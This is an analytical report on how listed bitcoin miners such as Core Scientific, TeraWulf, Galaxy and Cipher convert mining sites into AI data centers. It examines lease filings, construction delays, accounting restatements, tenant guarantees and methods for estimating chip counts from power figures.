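Denton accounts for much of the missing capacity in 2025, and Core Scientific disclosed trouble with its CoreWeave projects long before CoreWeave did. In February 2025 it reported that it had delayed some construction to improve the design for GPUs, according to Dow Jones' *CoreWeave’s Staggering Fall From Market Grace Highlights AI Bubble Fears* (2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article. On its earnings call that month, it moved one project from 2025 to early 2026. Longport thinks the project was probably Denton. It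 also cites insiders who said Microsoft had reduced some of its contracts with CoreWeave because of delays there, a claim neither company's filings confirm.

Heavy rain and wind then kept contractors from pouring concrete in the summer of 2025, delaying work by about 60 days, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Journal. Core Scientific disclosed weather-related delays in August.

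By then CoreWeave had agreed to buy Core Scientific, its landlord, in an all-stock merger worth about $9 billion. The companies had signed the deal in July, and Core Scientific's shareholders were due to vote on it on October 30. Because the deal was pending, Core Scientific held no conference call with its October results, so analysts had no chance to ask about Denton. The results release mentioned delays in converting mines only in a long list of risks. Shareholders then rejected the merger, after the hedge fund Two Seas Capital argued that it undervalued the company and would expose them to CoreWeave's volatile shares.

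In May, CoreWeave forecast 2025 revenue of $4.9 billion to $5.1 billion, and it later raised that forecast. On November 10 it lowered its guidance, blaming an outside data-center developer that was behind schedule. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that the problem affected one data center, but chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal corrected him, saying it affected one data-center provider, which could mean several sites. Intrator repeated the mistake on television the next day before correcting himself, and CoreWeave's shares fell about 16%.

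The Journal named Denton and Core Scientific in its December 15 report, which said that completion of about 260 MW intended for OpenAI had been delayed by several months and that design changes had delayed other data centers too. This was the first widely read account to connect the construction problems, the site, the tenant and the customer, and it came about ten months after Core Scientific's first notice. Several of these facts were already public, but in different companies' documents. An analyst who compared Core Scientific's reports with CoreWeave's could have seen the risk to CoreWeave's forecast by August.

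CoreWeave then filled the finished halls quickly. Denton had only a few racks in November but more than 16,000 GPUs by the end of December, including over 2,000 that CoreWeave brought online in a single day, according to internal messages described in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). Installing GPUs in a finished hall can therefore take only weeks, so someone who waited for chips to arrive before paying attention to Denton would have had very little warning.

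Denton's seven contracted buildings were operating by July 2026. Texas records show a $110 million fit-out of an eighth, due to finish by May 31, 2027.

### The suit against CoreWeave

On January 12, 2026, a shareholder named Raymond Masaitis sued CoreWeave and three of its executives, including Intrator and Agrawal, in federal court in New Jersey. Core Scientific is not a defendant. Masaitis's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that the defendants overstated CoreWeave's ability to meet demand and understated the risk of relying on a single data-center supplier. He seeks damages under Rule 10b-5 for people who bought CoreWeave's securities between March 28 and December 15, 2025.

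The complaint relies heavily on the Journal's report, including its finding that Core Scientific had flagged delays about nine months before CoreWeave lowered its guidance. Masaitis can argue that CoreWeave must have known of a problem its own landlord had announced, while CoreWeave can answer that investors could have read the same announcements, so it hid nothing from them.

Particle.news' *CoreWeave Securities Class Action Filed Over Capacity and Supplier Risk Claims* described the case ahead of a March 13, 2026 deadline for investors who wanted to lead it. At the time, the court had not certified a class and the allegations were unproven. Published accounts of the suit report no finding that CoreWeave misled anyone. The companies confirmed only that construction ran late and that CoreWeave cut its forecast as a result.

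### Demolition that the accounts missed

Core Scientific's accounts also misstated what was happening to its buildings. The company should have written down mining facilities when it committed to demolishing them, but it kept their old value on its books and counted it as part of the cost of the new data centers. It found the error while preparing its 2025 accounts and changing auditors from CBIZ to KPMG.

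In March 2026, the company told investors to stop relying on the affected statements, which went back to the second quarter of 2024. It had overstated its property by $124.7 million as of September 30, 2025. The correction didn't change its revenue or total cash flow, but management concluded that its financial controls had been ineffective at the end of both 2024 and 2025.

The corrected figures give fairly close dates for the decisions to demolish. Write-downs totaled $97.3 million in the first nine months of 2024. The company lists the second quarter as the first one affected, and none of the write-downs came in the third, so they belong in the second, the same quarter as the first CoreWeave conversion contracts. Another $25.6 million falls in the fourth quarter, when the company publicly identified Denton as a conversion.

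Correct accounts would have shown the first write-down in the August 2024 quarterly report, giving readers financial evidence, separate from the press releases, that Core Scientific was really giving up mining buildings. The contracts behind the conversions were public, but the accounting error delayed this evidence by about 19 months, by which time three of Denton's buildings were already running AI.

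Even the corrected accounts are a limited record of construction. The published totals don't identify the buildings, and a write-down is weak evidence of a site's physical state on a given day because it can come before demolition.

The reporting became faster after the correction. Core Scientific recorded a $266.5 million write-down of property in the first quarter of 2026. Early that year, it had begun converting its mine in Pecos, Texas, where it used 300 MW of gross power for bitcoin, so the write-down may well be connected to the conversion.

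### The end of mining

Core Scientific's mining business had been visibly shrinking. The company operated about 197,600 mining machines, including customers' machines, in September 2024 and about 156,600 a year later. Revenue from mining for itself fell from $57.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $12.3 million in the same quarter of 2026, when AI hosting supplied about 92% of total revenue.

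On November 5, 2026, Sullivan told investors that the company expected to complete its exit from bitcoin mining by the end of the year. The company was more cautious in its written results, where, as Ehsan points out, it said only that it would repurpose its remaining mining sites as circumstances allowed. The exit makes financial sense, since the company lost $12.2 million mining for its own account in the second quarter, before general overheads. But its record on dates is a reason to wait for confirmation.

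Core Scientific's next tenant, the chip designer AMD, has leased about 530 MW across five sites, with leases starting in 2027. If the company keeps to its plan, some of the last mines could be empty or under construction for months before AI chips arrive.

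## What did TeraWulf's leases with Fluidstack reveal, and when?

TeraWulf named the site, the tenant and the guarantor of its largest AI project in New York one day after signing the first leases. It finished the first building nearly eleven months later, less than two weeks after the deadline. The second building could still open on time, but the third will almost certainly be late. The leases didn't name the company whose AI would run there, so outsiders had to infer it from other statements.

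### The first AI tenant

TeraWulf is a listed bitcoin miner based in Maryland. Its main site, Lake Mariner, is on part of the grounds of a former coal-fired power station in western New York. At the end of September 2025, the company had energized 245 MW there for bitcoin mining but only 22.5 MW for AI (TeraWulf, 2025).

That first AI capacity was for Core42, a cloud company owned by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group with close ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates. TeraWulf had announced its leases with Core42 in December 2024. They cover 72.5 MW of gross power, or 60 MW of critical IT load, and should bring in about $1.1 billion over ten years. TeraWulf's disclosures thus showed that a company linked to a foreign state would be using AI chips in New York.

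TeraWulf's accounts gave some independent support for the announcement. The company reported no AI rent in the first half of 2025, but its deferred rent liability (money received for rent it had not yet earned) rose by $90 million. Core42, its only AI tenant at the time, had therefore probably paid about ten months' rent in advance, which companies rarely do for a building they don't expect to use.

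Core42 began paying regular rent in the third quarter of 2025, after TeraWulf delivered two small buildings totaling 18 MW. The remaining 42 MW, in a building called CB-2, ran late. TeraWulf (2025) said on its November call that it expected to deliver CB-2 near the end of the year, subject to the tenant's requests for changes. By late February, only half of CB-2 was operating. TeraWulf had energized all 60 MW by the time it reported first-quarter results, according to its *Earnings Release* (2026).

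### Three leases in five days

On August 13, 2025, TeraWulf signed two ten-year leases with Fluidstack, a private company that supplies AI computing to others. It announced them the next day, although the Form 8-K wasn't due until August 19. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), TeraWulf promised more than 200 MW of critical IT load in two phases during 2026. It told investors that the first 40 MW would open in the first half of 2026 and the rest by the end of the year, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *TeraWulf, Inc. Q2 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The main text of the filing doesn't include the first of these deadlines.

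The Form 8-K also disclosed that TeraWulf had agreed to pay the property broker CBRE a $30 million commission, plus about $20 million if Fluidstack leased more space by March 31, 2026, a sign that another deal might follow. Almost immediately, on August 18, TeraWulf (2025) announced that Fluidstack had leased another building, CB-5, which would add 160 MW and begin operating in the second half of 2026. TeraWulf also disclosed that the two companies were discussing still more capacity, although it had no general duty to reveal such talks.

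Fluidstack doesn't file reports with the SEC, but its law firm, Cooley, published matching figures the same day. *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) put the three leases at more than 360 MW and about $6.7 billion. Cooley had a client to promote, so its announcement isn't independent confirmation, but it shows both sides describing the same deal.

TeraWulf also disclosed much more about location than Core Scientific had. An agreement attached to the Form 8-K placed the project on about 43.5 acres of a 621-acre property in the town of Somerset and gave the landlord's street address. Anyone with satellite images could have started watching the site in August 2025.

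### Promise and delivery, building by building

| Building | Critical IT load | Promise in August 2025 | State in early November 2026 | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-3 | 42 MW | Open by the end of June 2026 | Open; lease began July 13 | 13 days at most |
| CB-4 | 168 MW | Open by the end of 2026 | Two of four halls energized but not yet earning rent | None yet |
| CB-5 | 168 MW | Begin operating in the second half of 2026 | Due by the end of March 2027 | Up to three months, if the new date holds |

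Part of CB-3 may have met the deadline. TeraWulf (2026) reported 81 MW earning revenue at Lake Mariner on June 30. Subtracting Core42's 60 MW leaves 21 MW, which is half of CB-3. The company finished delivering the building in early July, although *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) gives July 13 as the formal start of the lease. The lead time was therefore nearly eleven months to full delivery, and perhaps ten and a half months or less to the first billable capacity.

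Most of the megawatts are in the other two buildings. At CB-4, Fluidstack's equipment was running on site power in the first two halls by early November, and TeraWulf expected rent to start shortly. Those two halls hold about 84 MW if the building's four halls are the same size. Counting them as billable would have raised the Lake Mariner total from 102 MW to 186 MW. TeraWulf expected to open the last two halls before the end of the year, which would meet the original promise but left little time to deal with further problems.

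In February, TeraWulf (2026) expected to energize the CB-5 building in the fourth quarter of 2026. In its first-quarter results, the company still expected to deliver both CB-4 and CB-5 and begin earning rent on them that year. In its August 5 release, it wrote that CB-5 "remains targeted" for early 2027, so someone who read only that release wouldn't have known that the date had moved.

Nazar Khan, TeraWulf's chief technology officer, gave more detail on the earnings call that day (TeraWulf, 2026). He said the two main difficulties were a shortage of electricians and design changes that continued after construction had begun. The company had hired a second electrical contractor and was planning for about 1,000 electricians at the peak. It had also amended some of the Fluidstack leases to increase their capacity, charge for changes the tenant had requested and set new delivery dates for each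 hall.

The amendments make it harder to judge whether TeraWulf is on time. The company can now accurately describe CB-5 as on schedule because the schedule has changed, but the building is late by the schedule promised in August 2025. TeraWulf planned to energize CB-5's first hall at the very beginning of January. At CB-4, the first hall was due to be energized in late September, and several weeks after that date the first halls had still not begun to earn rent. If CB-5 follows the same pattern, it may not have any billable capacity until February or later, about 18 months after the first announcement.

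Revenue provided a rough check on these statements until the summer. The Core42 and Fluidstack contracts average about $1.8 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the $31.9 million of AI rent in the second quarter of 2026 corresponds to about 72 MW, which fits a campus that grew from 60 MW to 81 MW during the quarter. The $63 million in the third quarter would correspond to about 140 MW, but TeraWulf reported only 102 MW. The excess may have come from charges for the tenant's changes or from reimbursed costs. Anyone relying on revenue alone would have thought part of CB-4 was already open.

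TeraWulf's revenue from bitcoin mining fell 69.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and AI leases supplied about 83% of its total revenue, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). TeraWulf was also reusing some of its mining infrastructure for the AI project. Lake Mariner still differs from Denton, because TeraWulf put up new AI buildings on a campus where it continued to mine. An observer waiting for the mine to close would have noticed the conversion far too late.

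### Google's guarantee

Google promised to pay some of Fluidstack's obligations if Fluidstack couldn't. This backstop was $1.8 billion when TeraWulf announced the first two leases and rose to $3.2 billion with CB-5, as The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025) reported. In return, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for TeraWulf stock at one cent a share. The first set covered about 41 million shares and the second 32.5 million, enough together for a 14% stake.

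Google's guarantee is good evidence that the leases were real, because Google was accepting a large potential bill for a tenant it had strong reason to investigate. It is much weaker evidence about the opening dates. Google's obligation under each lease takes effect only when that lease begins, so TeraWulf and its lenders, not Google, carry the risk that the building is never finished.

This timing created a useful signal in July 2026, when TeraWulf delivered CB-3 and so met the conditions for $600 million of Google's support to take effect. A miner can call a building "complete" somewhat loosely, but it would be harder to invent an event that makes another company responsible for $600 million. The remaining $2.6 billion should take effect as the leases on CB-4 and CB-5 begin, giving outsiders two more milestones to look for.

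If Fluidstack stops paying or becomes insolvent, the agreement also requires Google to either take over the lease or pay a fee to end it. Google can choose the fee only if the default comes after the first six years, or if the equipment in the building can draw less than half of an agreed number of megawatts. TeraWulf left that number blank in the published form. To apply the second condition, the parties may one day have to establish how much computing equipment is installed, a measurement an arms-control inspector would also want.

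If Google paid the fee, it would also receive a share in Akela Data, the TeraWulf subsidiary that leases the buildings to Fluidstack. Google could therefore become a tenant or part-owner of the site without any physical change that satellite images could show.

### Which companies do the filings name?

According to the Form 8-K, Somerset Operating Company owns the 43.5 acres and leases them to TeraWulf Brookings, which leases them to Akela. Akela then leases the buildings to Fluidstack. The filing names Google as guarantor but doesn't name Fluidstack's customers.

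| Role | Lake Mariner (Fluidstack buildings) | Abernathy, Texas | Hawesville, Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Akela, on land owned by Somerset | Joint venture of TeraWulf and Fluidstack | TeraWulf |
| Tenant | Fluidstack | Fluidstack | Anthropic |
| Guarantor | Google | Google | Google |
| End user | Not named in the leases' Form 8-K | Not named in the announcement | Anthropic, as tenant |

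Lenders are the main reason for so much detail. In October 2025 TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of bonds to pay for the Lake Mariner buildings, and Fluidstack's rent is meant to repay them. If Brookings lost its lease from Somerset, Fluidstack could lose its right to the buildings and the lenders could lose the rent, so the companies signed a separate agreement to protect Fluidstack's lease if one of the leases above it failed. Google also agreed to pay any termination fee directly into an account designated for the lenders, and it has pledged its warrants for their benefit until its guarantee takes effect.

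Lenders need to know who will pay, and that may not be the company that uses the chips. The Form 8-K mentions but doesn't name "certain providers" that have equipment at the site and can sometimes take over the leases. The agreement with Google also protects any "Strategic Customer" that buys at least 200 MW of services from Fluidstack. A customer that large would need nearly all of CB-3 and CB-4. The clause suggests that the parties had such a customer in mind in August 2025, but it doesn't prove that one existed.

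Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, will probably use the space that Fluidstack leased at Lake Mariner. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would build data centers with Fluidstack in New York and Texas, the two states where Fluidstack was already working with TeraWulf. In August 2026 Paul Prager, TeraWulf's chief executive, told investors that the new Kentucky lease "expands our relationship with Anthropic." TeraWulf had not announced an earlier lease with Anthropic, so Prager was probably referring to space that Anthropic would use through Fluidstack. This circumstantial evidence is strong, but it doesn't show how much of Lake Mariner Anthropic will occupy.

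### The joint venture in Abernathy

Fluidstack used Google's credit at other sites too. In September 2025 it signed a Texas lease with the miner Cipher, for which Google guaranteed $1.4 billion, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue* (2025). A month later it formed a joint venture with TeraWulf to build an AI campus in Abernathy, Texas. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack* gives the terms as 168 MW of critical IT load, a 25-year commitment worth $9.5 billion and a $1.3 billion guarantee from Google. The target delivery date was the second half of 2026.

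The Abernathy venture made TeraWulf's totals confusing. In November 2025 the company reported leases for more than 520 MW at Lake Mariner alone. In February 2026 it reported 522 MW for Lake Mariner and Abernathy together, though it hadn't lost a customer. The November total appears to be gross power. The February total is critical IT load, and it adds up only if it includes just TeraWulf's half of Abernathy. The two campuses had about 606 MW of critical IT load under lease, 84 MW more than the February total.

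By August 2026 TeraWulf had agreed to sell its 50.1% interest for about $530 million because it preferred projects it controlled itself. Once the sale closes, it will have much less reason to report on Abernathy. Fluidstack is private, so investors may stop receiving regular updates unless the buyer is a listed company that considers the campus material. The early filings that disclosed this large AI site would remain available, but no later filing may ever confirm when it opened.

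Fluidstack may have other deals that its partners haven't announced. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025) counts the venture as the firm's sixth Fluidstack deal of the year, but the three TeraWulf leases, the Cipher lease and the venture add up to five. Cooley may instead have counted the venture and its lease separately.

### A smelter in Kentucky

TeraWulf's next large project, a campus it calls Justified, is at a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, rather than at a bitcoin mine. Century Aluminum idled the smelter in 2022. Smelters use a lot of electricity around the clock, and this one left behind a working substation and access to about 480 MW of grid power. TeraWulf named Hawesville when it announced the purchase in early February 2026, months before it announced a tenant. But its annual results later that month mentioned only a "brownfield"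 site (previously developed land) in Kentucky, so someone who read only those results wouldn't have known where to look.

The public therefore learned about the Hawesville site before its customer, the reverse of Core Scientific's conversions. By August 5 TeraWulf had signed Anthropic to 20-year leases on about 401 MW of critical IT load, worth roughly $19 billion. On November 4 it disclosed that Google would guarantee the leases (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*). Each guarantee takes effect only when the last hall under that lease is ready, and it ends if Anthropic obtains a sufficiently strong credit rating. Google could therefore stop backing the project's financing without any change in who uses the machines.

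Hawesville is less certain than Lake Mariner. In November TeraWulf was driving foundation piles and had an agreement with the engineering firm Fluor to construct all three buildings, but it still had to borrow much of the estimated $4 billion to $4.5 billion cost. The schedule may have slipped slightly. In August the company expected to deliver all the capacity by early 2028, but by November its target was as late as the end of June. If the first hall opens in late 2027, investors will have had well over a year's notice of the site and the tenant.

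These disclosures were as informative about a former smelter as about a mine, because securities law applies to the listed company regardless of how the land was used before. Someone tracking only known bitcoin mines would have missed the smelter site, Hawesville. But TeraWulf also announced some sites that may never open. In November 2025, the company planned to begin AI operations in 2027 at Cayuga, another site in upstate New York. By August 2026, it was calling what appears to be the same site Lake Hawkeye and expected no operations there until about 2029.

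## Do other listed miners announce conversions as early, and do the sites open on time?

Galaxy, Cipher and IREN announced their AI deals about as far ahead as Core Scientific and TeraWulf did. So far, AI capacity at the three companies has opened roughly 9 to 15 months after they announced a signed contract. They varied more in whether they opened on time. Galaxy opened its first halls on schedule, while Cipher missed the date for its largest lease.

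The table shows seven of their contracts as of early November 2026. Megawatt figures are for critical IT load, except Black Pearl's, which is for gross power.

| Site, tenant and size | Starting point | First disclosed | Promised | First billable capacity | Lead time | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy, Helios Phase I: CoreWeave, 133 MW | Working mine | November 2024, tenant unnamed; lease March 28, 2025 | End of June 2026 | April to June 2026 | 17 to 19 months, or 12 to 15 from the lease | None reported |
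| Galaxy, Helios Phase II: CoreWeave, 260 MW | New buildings at the same site | Spring 2025 | During 2027 | Not delivered; due from the first half of 2027 | About 20 months or more, if on time | None so far |
| Cipher, Black Pearl: Amazon, 300 MW | Working mine | November 3, 2025 | From July 2026, with rent from August | August 2026, for 18 MW | About 9 months | None for the first rent |
| Cipher, Barber Lake: Fluidstack, 168 MW | New building on land with power | September 25, 2025 | End of September 2026 | Not delivered; first halls due by the end of 2026 | More than 13 months | At least 1 month, perhaps 6 for the last halls |
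| Cipher, Barber Lake expansion: Fluidstack, 39 MW | Same site | November 20, 2025 | End of January 2027 | Not delivered; due by the end of March 2027 | Up to 16 months | Up to 2 months |
| Cipher, Stingray: Amazon, 70 MW | New building | By the first-quarter 2026 earnings call | – | Not delivered; building shell due by the end of 2026 | – | – |
| IREN, Childress: Microsoft, 200 MW | New buildings at a working mine | November 2025 | In stages during 2026 | By August 2026, for 50 MW | Under 10 months | None so far |

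Only three of these seven contracts have produced billable capacity, and all seven belong to companies that publicized them heavily to investors. Hut 8, Riot and other miners have also signed AI tenants, and their projects could be slower or less visible.

### Galaxy's punctual conversion

Galaxy, a New York company that trades and invests in digital assets, bought Helios when it was a 180 MW bitcoin mine in West Texas, according to The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave*. In November 2024, Galaxy announced an agreement with a large cloud company that it didn't name. In March 2025, it named the customer as CoreWeave, which would take 133 MW for 15 years, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Galaxy Digital pivots from crypto to AI, signs 200MW deal with CoreWeave*.

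The November agreement was presumably preliminary, because the lease came four months later. Another miner might have announced nothing until the binding lease in March. Announcing in November accounts for about a quarter of this contract's lead time, which is the longest in the table among contracts that have delivered.

By the time Galaxy named CoreWeave, it had begun demolishing parts of the 126,000-square-foot mining building. It planned to start unplugging the mining machines in the second quarter of 2025, so some were probably still running during the demolition.

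Galaxy handed over the first hall in April 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Galaxy Targets Full 133 MW CoreWeave Delivery at Helios*. Galaxy later announced that it had delivered all 133 MW on schedule and that rent had begun in the second quarter. The claim that delivery was on time comes from Galaxy itself, but it fits the original promise to finish by the end of June.

Galaxy may have been on time partly because it promised a slower pace. It gave itself 15 months from signing the lease to deliver 133 MW, or about 9 MW a month. Cipher promised about 14 MW a month at Barber Lake, and Core Scientific promised about 15 MW a month in its first CoreWeave contracts. Both were late. Three projects are too few to establish a rule, but they give some reason to add a few months to the promised date when a miner commits to more than 10 MW a month.

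CoreWeave also had an option on another 260 MW at Helios and an exclusive right to negotiate for 133 MW more. It exercised the option within weeks of the lease, according to TipRanks' *CoreWeave exercises option to access additional IT load at Helios data center*, and has since committed to the last 133 MW. The total of 526 MW uses all 800 MW of gross power that Galaxy had under contract at the time. CoreWeave's options were a good guide to what it later leased, as they were at Core Scientific.

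### The Amazon lease that a reporter put at the wrong site

On November 3, 2025, Cipher Mining (renamed Cipher Digital in February 2026) announced a 15-year, $5.5 billion lease with Amazon's cloud business for 300 MW. *Cipher Mining adds Amazon Web Services as data center client* (Foxley, 2025) reported that Amazon would use Cipher's Barber Lake site.

That was almost certainly a mistake. Fluidstack had already leased 244 MW of gross power at Barber Lake, and 17 days later it took another 56 MW, which filled the 300 MW campus. Cipher has leased out three campuses totaling 700 MW. Barber Lake accounts for 300 MW and Stingray for 100 MW, which leaves exactly 300 MW for Black Pearl, a working bitcoin mine. The dates also match, since Amazon's rent was due to start in August 2026 and Black Pearl's first rent arrived that summer.

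The announcement gave the tenant, size and date but apparently not the site, and the trade press named the wrong one. Satellite images ordered that week based on those reports would have shown Fluidstack's building instead of Amazon's. Readers could have caught the error by adding up the megawatts at each campus, but only after Cipher published the Fluidstack expansion.

Cipher's revenue fell from $60 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $35 million in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because it was winding down mining at Black Pearl, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Cipher Digital Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. By then it had finished demolition there and begun building the second phase. Investors could therefore see from Cipher's accounts that a mine was closing, several months before its AI tenant paid any rent.

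Cipher delivered the first 18 MW in August 2026 and said this was early, at the tenant's request. It may have been early by a later schedule, but it was on time by the one Foxley reported the previous November, which had the site going live from July and rent starting in August.

Cipher had also delivered only 18 MW. If Black Pearl has about the same ratio of critical to gross power as Barber Lake, Amazon will eventually have around 210 MW for its computers, so this was less than a tenth of the total. The first rent supports the 18 MW figure. Amazon's lease averages $367 million a year, or about $1.75 million per megawatt of critical IT load, so 18 MW should bring in about $5.2 million over August and September. Cipher reported $5.85 million of lease revenue for the quarter, according to International Business Times' *Cipher Digital Stock Jumps 18% as AI Data Center Rebound Gains Steam* (2026).

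None of that revenue came from Barber Lake, which had not yet earned any rent. Someone who knew only about the Fluidstack lease might have taken the revenue as proof that the site had opened on time.

### A tenant that moved in before the rent began

Barber Lake, where Google is backing Fluidstack's lease, was easier to follow. In its first announcement, Cipher Mining (2025) named the tenant, the site and the town (Colorado City, Texas), and promised 168 MW by September 2026. Two months later it added 39 MW, due by January 2027.

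As late as August 2026, Cipher had not publicly changed either target date. The Energy Mag's *Cipher Digital Secures 900 MW Texas Site Option* still listed September 30 and January 31, taken from Cipher's annual report. On November 2, more than a month after the first deadline, Cipher announced that the halls would open in stages between the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.

Cipher announced the new timetable along with an extension of the lease from 10 years to 20, which raised the site's contracted revenue to about $9.1 billion. Coverage of the results focused on that figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Q3 2026* (2026) gave the new dates but didn't mention that the original date had passed.

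The extension partly compensated Cipher for changes to the building. A Chinese account of the earnings call, 金融界's *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), reports that the tenant's changing requirements added $409 million of work. Fluidstack reimbursed about $50 million, and Cipher paid the remaining $359 million in return for the longer lease. Construction was expected to cost about $13 million per megawatt, up from the $9 million to $11 million Cipher estimated when it signed. TeraWulf also blamed design changes for delays at its Fluidstack buildings, so an early announcement may describe a building that the tenant hasn't finished designing.

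By August, before its rent began, Fluidstack was occupying part of the building and installing network racks, an arrangement builders call beneficial use. These racks connect the machines that train AI models but don't do the training themselves. Fluidstack also had equipment running at TeraWulf's CB-4 building before it owed rent there. Computers could therefore be working at a site for weeks before any revenue appears in the owner's accounts, so a lead time measured to the first rent can overstate how much warning outsiders had.

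In response to these problems, Cipher now aims to complete 30% to 60% of a project's design before it signs a lease. Tyler Page, its chief executive, told investors that Cipher and its tenants had signed the early leases before settling the designs because both sides wanted speed. The change could make Cipher's announcements later but its opening dates more reliable, and could do the same for other miners if they adopt it.

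Page also said Cipher was considering agreements under which a tenant would reimburse construction costs before signing a final lease. A large agreement might need its own Form 8-K, which would give outsiders earlier notice than the lease. If the agreement were too small to be material, Cipher could start work for a tenant without disclosing it publicly.

### What if the miner is its own customer?

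All the deals in the table have an outside customer. A miner can also put its own AI chips in its halls and either sell computing time to many small customers or use the chips itself. IREN sells computing time this way in British Columbia, where it replaced mining machines with GPUs in existing halls. Such a conversion doesn't produce a lease, the document that revealed most of the other projects.

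Other documents can take its place. AI chips usually cost more than the building around them, so the company will probably need to borrow and report the loan. Retiring the mining machines can also produce a write-down, as it did at IREN. IREN also has a reason to announce its chip purchases, because it wants customers and a higher share price.

The order for the chips is less certain to appear in a filing. A company whose established business is renting out GPUs can argue that buying more is part of its ordinary business. SEC rules still require it to disclose an ordinary contract for property or equipment if the price exceeds 15% of its fixed assets. For a company with $4 billion of fixed assets, that threshold is $600 million. If each GPU cost $50,000, including its share of the server and network, the company could order almost 12,000 in one contract without exceeding the threshold. It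 could also spread a bigger purchase over several genuinely separate orders.

The notice would probably be shorter too. A new building takes about a year, while GPUs can go into a finished hall within weeks, as they did at Denton. Most mining halls need new cooling and backup power first, but a company that had already installed these could finish a swap soon after the chips arrived. A miner might give a few months' notice if it voluntarily announces a GPU order, but could give none if it discloses only what is required.

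Delays are also hard to measure in these cases. A landlord promises its tenant a delivery date and usually discloses it to investors, but a company filling its own data halls can change its schedule without breaking a contract. If it uses the chips for its own AI work, it won't have billable capacity either, so outsiders would have to look for rising spending on equipment and electricity while mining revenue falls.

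### Options, pipelines and deals that may never happen

None of the seven contracts in the table is known to have been cancelled, but a list compiled from announcements will make conversions look more certain than they are. Companies publicize new deals, whereas a letter of intent can fail without ever becoming public, and an option can expire without a Form 8-K. Lapsed deals are therefore much harder to find than successful ones.

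Sites without a tenant are a more common source of false alarms. Miners often describe these as a "pipeline," meaning sites where they might build if they get power, money and a customer. When Cipher announced the first Fluidstack lease in September 2025, it claimed a pipeline of about 2.4 gigawatts (GW), or 2,400 megawatts (MW). By November 2026 its near-term pipeline had grown to about 5.9 GW. It had leased out 0.7 GW, but only 18 MW was in use, at Black Pearl, which needed perhaps 26 MW of gross power. For every gross megawatt in use, Cipher had roughly 27 under lease and more than 220 in the pipeline.

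Some pipeline sites are little more than a right to buy land. In August 2026 Cipher disclosed an option on about 288 acres near San Antonio, a site it calls Apollo, which could take up to 900 MW. It didn't name a tenant, give a timetable or disclose the option's price. At 900 MW, Apollo would have more capacity than Cipher's three leased campuses combined, and a headline about its size could easily mislead readers into thinking that Cipher was about to build it.

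Better-developed projects can also wait a long time. Cipher announced a joint venture to develop a 1 GW site in West Texas, apparently the one it now calls Colchis, at the same time as the Amazon lease. A year later the site had only a conditional classification from the state's grid operator, and the final one was expected in December 2026. Competition for power is severe, and only 11 of about 150 conditionally studied projects obtained a different preliminary classification in the first round. Apollo and two other Cipher projects received that classification.

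Galaxy's figures show a smaller gap. Its Helios site has approval for 1.63 GW of gross power, and Galaxy says it could eventually reach 3.6 GW. CoreWeave has leased 0.8 GW of the approved power, but by mid-2026 it was paying to house computers that used about 0.2 GW.

Odessa, Cipher's last operating bitcoin mine, could be converted later. It produced about 296 bitcoin in the third quarter of 2026. Cipher is looking for a way to profit from the site's ready power supply by making it available for AI, but says it won't put its own equity into the project. The site has no tenant or building plan, so outsiders can only list it as a mine to check again.

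Which of these plans survive could depend on funding. Cipher's shares fell 62% in about a month before recovering somewhat in early November. Its third-quarter interest costs were $59 million, ten times its lease revenue. The three leased campuses are fairly well protected because Cipher has already borrowed for all of them and held about $3.7 billion of restricted cash at the end of June, much of it presumably for construction. The pipeline lacks this protection, and Cipher could drop most of it without breaking a lease.

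## Can a filing show how many AI chips a site will hold and who will use them?

A filing usually gives enough information to roughly estimate the number of chips, but rarely the number itself. It is even less reliable for identifying the end user, meaning the organization whose AI work runs on the machines. The end user tends to be named only if it signs the lease.

Filings describe the power, space and cooling that the site owner sells. CoreWeave pays $100 a month for each kilowatt at all but one of its Core Scientific sites, according to a filing by Core Scientific (2026), and the price doesn't depend on which chips it installs. An AI agreement would more likely limit chips or computing power than electrical power, since they determine what a site can do. Anyone comparing a filing with such a limit would first have to convert megawatts into chips or computing power.

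### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI makes the conversion with this formula:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The IT power used to estimate a site's chip count is its critical IT load, not its gross power. Core Scientific's sites for CoreWeave have about 900 MW of grid capacity but only 590 MW of critical IT load, so using the grid figure would overstate the number of chips by about half.

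Chip power is what one AI chip draws at full load, which the manufacturer publishes. Server overhead covers the power used by the rest of the server, including ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14, which adds 14%. For servers without a suitable data sheet, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, based on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server containing 72 B200 chips.

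TeraWulf's CB-3 building at Lake Mariner has 42 MW of critical IT load. If it held B200 chips in GB200 servers, each chip would draw up to 1.2 kilowatts (kW). Multiplying by 1.74 gives about 2.09 kW per chip, so 42 MW would support about 20,100 chips.

Epoch AI thinks the building actually contains Google's TPU v7 chips. Its *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts the number at 25,100, or about 1.67 kW per chip with overheads and 0.96 kW for the chip alone. The building could therefore hold a quarter more chips if they came from Google.

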